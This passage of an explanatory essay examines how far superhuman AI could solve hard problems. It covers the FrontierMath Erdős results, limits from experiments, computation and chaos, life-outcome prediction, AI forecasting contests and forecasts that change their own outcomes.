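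Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem already knew the answer, so a high score shows that AI can match expert mathematicians and work faster. To test whether AI can surpass them, Epoch built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures he considered important and difficult. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

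Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra settled two and the other models settled none. The models probably scored lower because they had to use Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied settings. The extra spending helped, but not in proportion to the cost. It brought the total to five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Astra succeeded every time on two of the five, but failed between two and five times on most of the others.

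Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them settled 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of these were in a large batch of results that OpenAI published that month from an unreleased model. A better model may have succeeded where more attempts with Astra did not, but it is hard to be sure because OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and announced solutions to at least 372.

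The 18-page proof shows that an AI can find an answer that mathematicians are able to check and understand but had not found in 80 years. In 1946 Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believed the conjecture until May 2026, when the model found a counterexample. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within weeks, mathematicians had checked the proof, simplified it and improved the result.

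### What the solved problems have in common

The problems that AlphaFold and the mathematical systems solved fit Hassabis's criteria of a clear objective and plenty of data, or a way to produce more. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, for example, and a mathematical model can attempt any number of proofs. Solutions to these problems were also easy to check. As Mint points out, answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes.

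The economic examples meet these conditions only in part:

| Problem | Clear objective | Data or practice | Cheap test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes: match the real shape | About 150,000 measured shapes | Yes: compare with a measured shape |
| Settling an Erdős conjecture | Yes: prove or disprove it | Unlimited attempts | Yes: run the proof through Lean |
| Finding what a rate rise does | Yes: the change in prices and jobs | Few comparable cases | No: nobody sees what would have happened without it |
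| Planning food deliveries | Yes, once someone lists the deliveries | Unlimited invented examples | Yes: add up the cost of each plan |
| Deciding who goes short of food | Only after people choose one | Past decisions, which may have been unfair | No |
| Choosing the best economic policy | Only after people choose one | Few comparable cases | No |

Planning deliveries is most like the solved problems, because it is easy to see which of two plans costs less, although it can be much harder to show that no cheaper plan exists. Forecasting inflation comes next, because anyone can compare this year's forecast with next year's prices. Working out the effect of an interest rate rise is harder still.

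The table describes what worked for the AI systems of 2020 to 2026. A superhuman AI might learn from much less data, as people sometimes do. The record is also biased, because researchers like to test AI on questions that are easy to mark. AI's successes in mathematics and its lack of a famous success in economics are therefore both weak evidence about whether it could succeed in economics.

### Kelly's and Amodei's limits

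Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the research and thinking about it. Scientists need experiments, many of which give contradictory results and lead to further experiments. Cells take time to grow, so the work takes months or years however clever the scientists are. He says that physicists who were a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider would learn nothing new.

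Simulation is an obvious way around this, and Hassabis proposes it for economics. Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Researchers still have to check the simulation against reality to make sure they haven't left out anything important, and those checks take as long as the real process does. A simulator might produce a thousand versions of an economy's next five years in an afternoon, but researchers would have to wait five years to see how accurate the predictions were. They could test the simulator on past years in the meantime, but the number of those is limited, and the AI may have already learned from them.

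AlphaFold partly supports Kelly, because it could not have learned to predict protein shapes without decades of laboratory measurements. But it also counts against him. After training, it predicted millions of shapes without a new experiment for each one, since the existing data contained far more than people had been able to extract from it.

Amodei is much more optimistic than Kelly, but he agrees that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He lists five limits on what it can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. An AI could analyse an interest rate rise in seconds, but households and firms would still take months or years to respond. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few observations to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger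 accelerator.

His third limit is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and the duty not to harm people. For example, a central bank could learn a lot by deliberately causing a severe recession, but it should not. The last is physical law. No AI can send a signal faster than light or create food from nothing.

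Amodei mainly treats human constraints, such as the bureaucracy around clinical trials, as things that slow or block useful advances. This leaves out cases where people disagree about what would count as an advance.

### Better experiments

The best reply to Kelly is that a more intelligent scientist can solve a problem with fewer experiments, by learning more from each one and choosing the next one better. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is infected and a laboratory can test any mixture of samples. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Testing a mixture of half the samples, and then repeatedly halving whichever group contains the infection, takes at most 10.

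This large improvement comes from intelligence alone, with no change in the equipment, but it has a limit. Each test has two possible results, so nine tests can distinguish at most 512 cases. No intelligence could guarantee finding the infected sample among 1,000 with nine tests.

Amodei makes a similar reply for biology. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory work and invents new ways to measure things, rather than a tool that only analyses the data people give it. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique such as gene editing. He thinks such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often with a much larger number of talented researchers. He also thinks the limits on what intelligence can achieve are tightest at first, and that intelligence can be used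 to get round many of them over time, but not physical laws.

A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. For many of them, nobody can be, but that isn't evidence that a way around them exists. The blood tests show that some limits can be proved, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects progress to speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics.

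The case that AI could succeed where people fail is weaker for setting interest rates than for biology. A biologist can run hundreds of experiments at once, whereas a central bank that meets eight times a year makes 80 rate decisions in a decade, all in the same economy. An AI could still help the bank learn more from each decision, for example by suggesting that it survey firms before and after every announcement or study daily card payments instead of quarterly totals.

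## Limits on computation and on forecasting chaotic systems

No one, however clever, can design nine blood tests that are guaranteed to find one infected sample among 1,000. Similar limits apply to every reasoner, including a superhuman AI. Some problems have no method that gives the right answer in every case, and for others every known method can take longer than anyone could wait. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors ruin long forecasts. But people often don't need what these limits rule out, such as a method that is right in every case.

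### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding one to a number never does. Programmers would like a tool that could tell them, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such tool can exist. A modern version of his proof goes as follows:

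1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker. It reads any program together with an input, and always answers correctly whether the program will stop on that input.
2. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and asks Checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Checker answers "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If Checker answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops.
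3. The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Checker answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Checker answers that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops.
4. Checker is wrong either way, so no program can do what Checker was supposed to do.

Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. An AI that runs on a computer is a program, so it has the same limit. Making it more intelligent would not help, because a programmer could construct a new case that the improved version would fail to answer correctly.

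The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but an AI could still settle many particular cases. Suppose a program checks each even number above two in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A proof that no such number exists would also prove that the program runs forever. AI systems that settle open conjectures are already answering questions of this sort.

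Most practical planning is hard because there can be too many possible plans to check, not because the problem is undecidable. If an agency has a finite list of plans and a way to score each one, a computer with enough time can find the best plan by scoring them all.

### Answers that take too long

Suppose a relief agency must decide, for each of 60 villages, whether to open a grain depot there. Sixty yes-or-no choices give 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup>, combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would take about 37 years to finish.

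A machine a million times faster would finish in about 20 minutes. But each extra village doubles the number of combinations, so in 37 years the faster machine could handle only about 80 villages, 20 more than the slower one. If the number of steps grew only as the cube of the number of villages, the faster machine could handle 100 times as many villages in the same time. A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases in practice.

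Checking every combination is the crudest possible method, and an intelligent planner would look for a shortcut. Whether shortcuts exist for a large family of such problems is the subject of the P versus NP question. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* defines the two classes:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. Even in the worst case, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its cube.
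- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

The question of whether a round trip of less than 1,000 kilometres through a given set of towns exists is in NP, because anyone who has such a route can prove that it exists by adding up the distances. Finding the route may take far longer, just as factoring the product of two ten-digit primes takes far longer than multiplying them.

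Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. The round-trip problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for all its cases would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*. If they are right, no superhuman AI will find a polynomial-time method for all cases of the round-trip problem.

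If P equals NP, the consequences could include cracking most online security systems and revolutionising science, according to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*. However, a polynomial-time method may still be too slow to use. If the number of steps grew as the hundredth power of the input's length, an input of length two would take 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

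### AI's claims about the limits of computation

AI systems may already have found a shortcut for 3-SAT that experts did not expect. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether any setting of a group of on-off switches satisfies every rule on a list, where each rule concerns at most three switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches.

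On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's algorithm takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time, so it would not settle P versus NP. It has no foreseeable practical use. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> switches. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could write down a problem of that size.

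Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's machine-checked version proves a slightly weaker result than its paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review, which had not yet reached a conclusion when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on it on 7 November. If the proofs hold up, they are a good reason to distrust confident claims about unproven limits. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long doubted the hypothesis.

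AI may also prove that some shortcuts do not exist. In November 2026 the same two companies published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians can calculate determinants of any size quickly, but have never found a fast method for permanents. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that, if Anthropic's proof is correct, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate every permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Lean accepted the proof, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked it.

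Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and proving one does not prove the other. Still, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. A superhuman AI might therefore confirm a limit on its own abilities.

Quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but they may not offer a general way around these limits. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* describes a claimed proof, also found by AI, that they can be exponentially faster only on problems with a suitable mathematical structure, at least when speed is measured by how many times the computer consults the input. Independent reviewers have not yet confirmed the proof.

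### Worst cases and ordinary cases

P ≠ NP would rule out a fast method that solves every case exactly. A relief agency needs only a good plan for its own 60 villages. Some villages may be so remote that they obviously need a depot, and others so close together that they can share one. Each choice the agency settles this way halves the number of combinations left to consider.

People have found the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units too long. That is less than a hundredth of one per cent, close enough for a delivery company to use. Researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer, to prove that his route was the shortest, according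 to Eurasia Review.

A theoretical result about protein folding looked more discouraging than it turned out to be. American Scientist's *Prototeins* (1998) describes a puzzle that Cyrus Levinthal posed in the 1960s about how a protein can fold in seconds when trying all its possible shapes would take eons. In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein*, Unger and Moult (1993) proved that, for a simplified model in which the protein lies on a grid, finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. They concluded that real proteins cannot fold by searching through all shapes for the one with the least energy.

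AlphaFold nevertheless showed that natural proteins are predictable. This is compatible with the hardness proof, which covers every chain that can be defined in the model, including chains that no organism makes. Cells need proteins that fold reliably, so evolution has probably favoured the ones that are easy to fold. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* also presents its hardness result as a claim about algorithms for a mathematical model and leaves open how the result relates to real molecules.

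Some problems have no structure that makes them easier to solve. People who design encryption choose problems whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find without the key. A superhuman AI might find a weakness in a particular cipher, but only if the cipher has one.

### How small errors ruin a forecast

For some forecasts, the calculation is manageable but the starting conditions are never known precisely enough. In a chaotic system, two states that are almost identical soon develop completely differently. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives the example of a ball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, because a slightly different point of impact sends the ball at a different angle. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as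 the disks.

Better instruments extend weather forecasts only a little. If errors in a forecast double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in 20 days (ten doublings), so each thousandfold improvement in measuring today's weather extends the forecast by about 20 days. To forecast a full year further ahead, meteorologists would need measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times more accurate. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that quantum physics forbids perfect measurement, so even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster would eventually be unable to improve its measurements further.

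In this simple picture, a given improvement in the data always extends the forecast by the same amount of time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the weather could be harder to predict than that. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to thunderstorms to storm systems a thousand kilometres across. Errors in the smallest motions double fastest, then spread to larger ones.

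Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error about thunderstorms takes four days to ruin the forecast for large storm systems. An error about motions half the size of a thunderstorm takes two days to affect the thunderstorms, an error about motions a quarter of the size takes one day to affect the motions half the size, and so on. Observing each finer level of detail adds half as much time as the one before, so the forecast extends to 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, which never exceeds eight, however detailed the data.

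It is less certain whether the real atmosphere behaves like this. Leung writes in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* that Lorenz himself suggested the horizon would become infinite if small motions carried little enough of the energy. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large weather patterns may often limit forecasts of smaller features. If so, forecasters would gain more from measuring large patterns better than from tracking small ones.

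Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues rather than to Lorenz's 1969 argument. Charney's group used an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

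### What AI weather models have achieved

Today's AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records. A typical model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts what it will be 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

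Neural networks can learn to forecast the weather from past data alone, which researchers once doubted was possible. One estimate was that this would take 10<sup>30</sup> years of records, but that figure applied only to the method of finding a past day almost identical to today and copying what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn patterns that apply to many different days and places.

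The AI models are weaker in other respects. They struggle to forecast extremes that have no precedent in their records. They also fail to reproduce the fast early growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made very small changes to the starting conditions, the differences grew very quickly in physics-based models but only slowly in AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent AI models.

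This weakness may partly explain why the forecasts are good. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster and the forecasts were useful only up to 2 days ahead.

The researchers had already found a similar pattern in a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on complete data at short intervals behaved more like the system itself, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks that saw only the slow variables at longer intervals. In both experiments, the models with the worse forecasts also took more steps to cover the same time, so their errors had more chances to build up. The researchers think AI models learn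 the average effect of small, fast motions without having to track each one. If so, the models do well partly because they ignore detail that would make their errors grow.

### Testing the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to test how far ahead a forecast could reach with the best possible starting conditions. They ran a forecast from the weather recorded on a date in 2020 and compared it with the actual weather over the following days. They then adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in weather records.

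They did this for 732 starting times. The adjustments cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent every time. They also adjusted 61 cases to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and retained detectable skill until day 33.

Forecasters could not have used this method at the time, because it requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave Pangu-Weather the same starting conditions, its error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Part of the improvement therefore seems to reflect a more accurate estimate of the real atmosphere, but much of it seems specific to GraphCast.

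Lorenz's argument is also hard to test with a model that lacks the fast-growing errors it depends on. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, in which such errors do occur, and that the atmosphere's large patterns may be less sensitive to small motions than Lorenz thought. That is possible, but to show that this helps forecasters, someone would need to find such good starting conditions without seeing the future. For now, the experiment is a reason not to treat two weeks as a fixed limit on forecasting, but it is not evidence that an AI could forecast the weather for a particular day next year.

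Chaos limits forecasts of particular events much more than forecasts of averages. In January, nobody can predict whether hail will fall on a particular wheat field on 10 June, even though June will probably be warmer than January. Similarly, an AI could give a sensible range for next year's harvest but could not promise an exact figure, because the harvest depends partly on weather that the AI cannot foresee.

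### Steering without long forecasts

People often want a forecast so they can control what happens, but control may require much less foresight. Suppose a ship's distance from its course doubles every hour if nobody corrects it. A drift of one metre becomes about a kilometre after ten hours. If the navigator checks the position every hour and steers the ship back to within a metre of its course, it never strays more than two metres. She needs to predict only the next hour, however long the voyage is.

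A sailor can stay on course by correcting errors only if she sees them in time and her rudder is strong enough. Nobody can steer the weather, but people can control how much it harms them. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant suggests asking an AI for plans that do not rely on predicting what can't be predicted. For example, a relief agency could store grain in several places and move it when a five-day forecast shows a flood coming. It would not need to know in spring which river will flood in autumn. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* similarly says that control usually means avoiding situations in which only a genius could succeed.

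More intelligence could greatly improve this kind of control. An AI could notice a small error sooner, choose a better correction, or design a food supply that copes with many different harvests. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that an AI could also outsmart people despite the limits chaos places on it. People face the same limits, so the AI would only have to do better than they do.

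A system is harder to steer when corrections take effect slowly. Someone who turns up a shower's hot tap and feels no change may turn it further, then get scalded when the hot water arrives. Central banks have a similar problem with interest rates. Households and firms take months or years to respond fully to a rate change, so a bank has to make its next decision before it has seen the full effect of the last one.

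## Predicting people who react to predictions

Unlike the weather, people can make a forecast wrong by reacting to it. They are also hard to predict when they never hear the forecast, mainly because much of what shapes their lives goes unrecorded.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Since about 2000, researchers have followed several thousand children born in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used data from this study for a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The 160 teams that submitted predictions had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

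The teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or received job training. The teams could build their models using the answers for half of the families. The organisers kept back the rest to mark the predictions. Interviewers had already collected all the answers, so no prediction could affect them.

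The organisers compared each model with a baseline that predicted the average for every family. Their measure, R², is 0 if a model's squared errors are as large as the baseline's, and 1 if the model makes no errors. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

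The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They may have found nearly all the predictive information in these records, or they may all have missed the same thing.

### Why the predictions were poor

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what went wrong, as they report in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's predictions.

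They divide a model's error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between children whose records are identical. Learning error comes from misjudging the average result for such children. Suppose two children have identical records but grade averages of 2 and 4. A model must predict the same number for both, and the best choice is 3, which gives an average squared error of 1, the irreducible error. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error. A more intelligent system could remove the 0.25, but it would need different information to reduce the 1.

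The interviews revealed several kinds of missing information. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after she turned nine her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades fell. Charles normally did well at his online school, but in the term the survey asked about, he was studying in the basement, where he often played video games, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Hennessey had told interviewers she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative answer available, but it did not convey that the two physically fought.

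A superhuman AI could write a better survey and might have learned more about Hennessey's home. No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded the death of Bella's father, because it happened later, but an AI might have estimated the risk of it.

Learning error is large because the possible combinations of facts are so many and the children so few. Even if all 12,942 items were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Asking more questions can reduce irreducible error but increases learning error. An expert could help by picking out the few facts that matter, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows which ones do. A superhuman AI might identify them, which would improve its predictions. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows how much of the error in this contest was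 learning error.

### Later attempts

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the same study and tried to predict 484 outcomes instead of six. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Using a single variable gave a median R² only 0.01 lower.

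A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But for height, a model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine did as well as the elaborate one.

These were conventional machine-learning methods, and Cantrell and colleagues say it is an open question how newer ones would perform. Some evidence from Britain is encouraging. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. The outcomes and data differ from those in the Fragile Families Challenge, so this does not show that a language model would have won it, but it suggests that written text contains information that ordinary survey answers miss.

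A central bank usually needs to predict averages rather than one child's grades or one firm's sales. Averages are easier to predict because individual surprises partly cancel out. Bella's misfortune has little effect on the average grade in her city. But the surprises cancel only if they are largely independent, and they are not when millions of people respond to the same news.

### AI and human forecasters

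Forecasting contests test whether AI can predict public events, such as elections, oil prices and new laws. Entrants give a probability for each event, and the organisers score the forecasts once the result is known. People with exceptional records are called superforecasters.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, now adjusts the average score *b* for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index, 100 × (1 − √*b*). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula.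 Without the adjustment, always answering 50 per cent scores 50 on the index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

ForecastBench has two types of question, according to Epoch AI. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and dataset questions are generated automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

Expert human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI in mid-2025. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with its professional forecasters on a scale where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots lost. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) claimed that one AI system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its tests included 498 questions reused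 from earlier research. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on old questions are unreliable, because information about the answers can leak into what the AI reads.

Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Superforecasters also led on both types of ForecastBench question in March, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

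By July, AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI models with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024, which is a real weakness in the comparison.

On market questions, entrants can see the current market price, so they could copy it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters came close but did not reliably beat it either.

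On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

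The contest lasted only four months, and its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the newspaper that human judgement is still better for forecasts that span years, but nobody has had time to test this properly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for a long time.

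The AIs' main advantage seems to be the amount of work they can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that AI has worse judgement than people but can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. More intelligence, or simply more effort, removes this kind of difficulty.

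Governments usually need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. For example, inflation may be high after interest rate rises simply because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation.

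### Forecasts that change the outcome

A contest entrant's forecast of the oil price has little effect on the price, but a forecast that millions of people hear may be self-affecting, meaning that its publication changes the outcome it describes.

Suppose a traffic service announces what share of drivers will take a certain road tomorrow. The higher the announced share, the more drivers go another way to avoid a jam. If the service announces a share *P*, the share who actually take the road is 0.8 − 0.5*P*. If it announces 80 per cent, only 40 per cent of drivers take the road, and if it announces 40 per cent, 60 per cent do.

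An accurate announcement must equal the share it produces, so *P* = 0.8 − 0.5*P*, which gives *P* = 0.8/1.5, or about 53 per cent. The service could also find this number by trial and error. If it announces 80 per cent on the first day, and on each later day announces the share that took the road the day before, the shares will be 40, 60, 50 and 55 per cent over the first four days and will eventually settle at about 53 per cent.

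Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's reactions are continuous and the outcome stays within fixed limits. "Continuous" means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The idea is easiest to see with a single share:

1. Let *R*(*P*) be the share that results from announcing *P*. Both lie between 0 and 1.
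2. If the service announces 0, the result cannot be lower than the announcement, so *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero or positive.
3. If it announces 1, the result cannot be higher, so *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero or negative.
4. As *P* rises from 0 to 1, *R*(*P*) − *P* changes without jumps. It must therefore equal zero somewhere, and at that point the announcement comes true.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but forecasters still have to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that they must know how people will react, including how far people will believe the forecast. A better model of people would help with this. The guarantee also has limits, since *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests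 on a very narrow class of data.

### When no forecast can come true

When the response to a prediction changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct prediction to make. Suppose a school gives extra teaching to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50 per cent. One pupil has a 70 per cent chance with the extra teaching and a 40 per cent chance without it. If the school's AI predicts 40 per cent, she gets the teaching and her chance becomes 70 per cent. If it predicts 70 per cent, she doesn't get the teaching and her chance is 40 per cent. Any other prediction is also wrong, because her chance is always either 70 or 40 per cent.

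More intelligence cannot produce a correct single forecast here, because the forecast also determines who gets help. The school does not need one, though. To help the pupil graduate, it needs to know her chance of graduating with the teaching and her chance without it, and an AI could report both correctly.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. Suppose there are many pupils like this one, and the AI predicts just under 50 per cent for a third of them and exactly 50 per cent for the rest. A third will then have a 70 per cent chance of graduating and two-thirds a 40 per cent chance, so half will graduate, as predicted. But the forecasts are useless for telling which pupils are likely to graduate.

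Perdomo also shows that an algorithm can learn to make such forecasts without knowing in advance how people react. It publishes forecasts, observes the results and adjusts, but it may need many attempts. In his result, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes about four times as many observations. A traffic service can collect observations every day, whereas a central bank makes only a few rate decisions a year. The method also assumes that people keep reacting in the same way while the algorithm learns.

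### When several forecasts would come true

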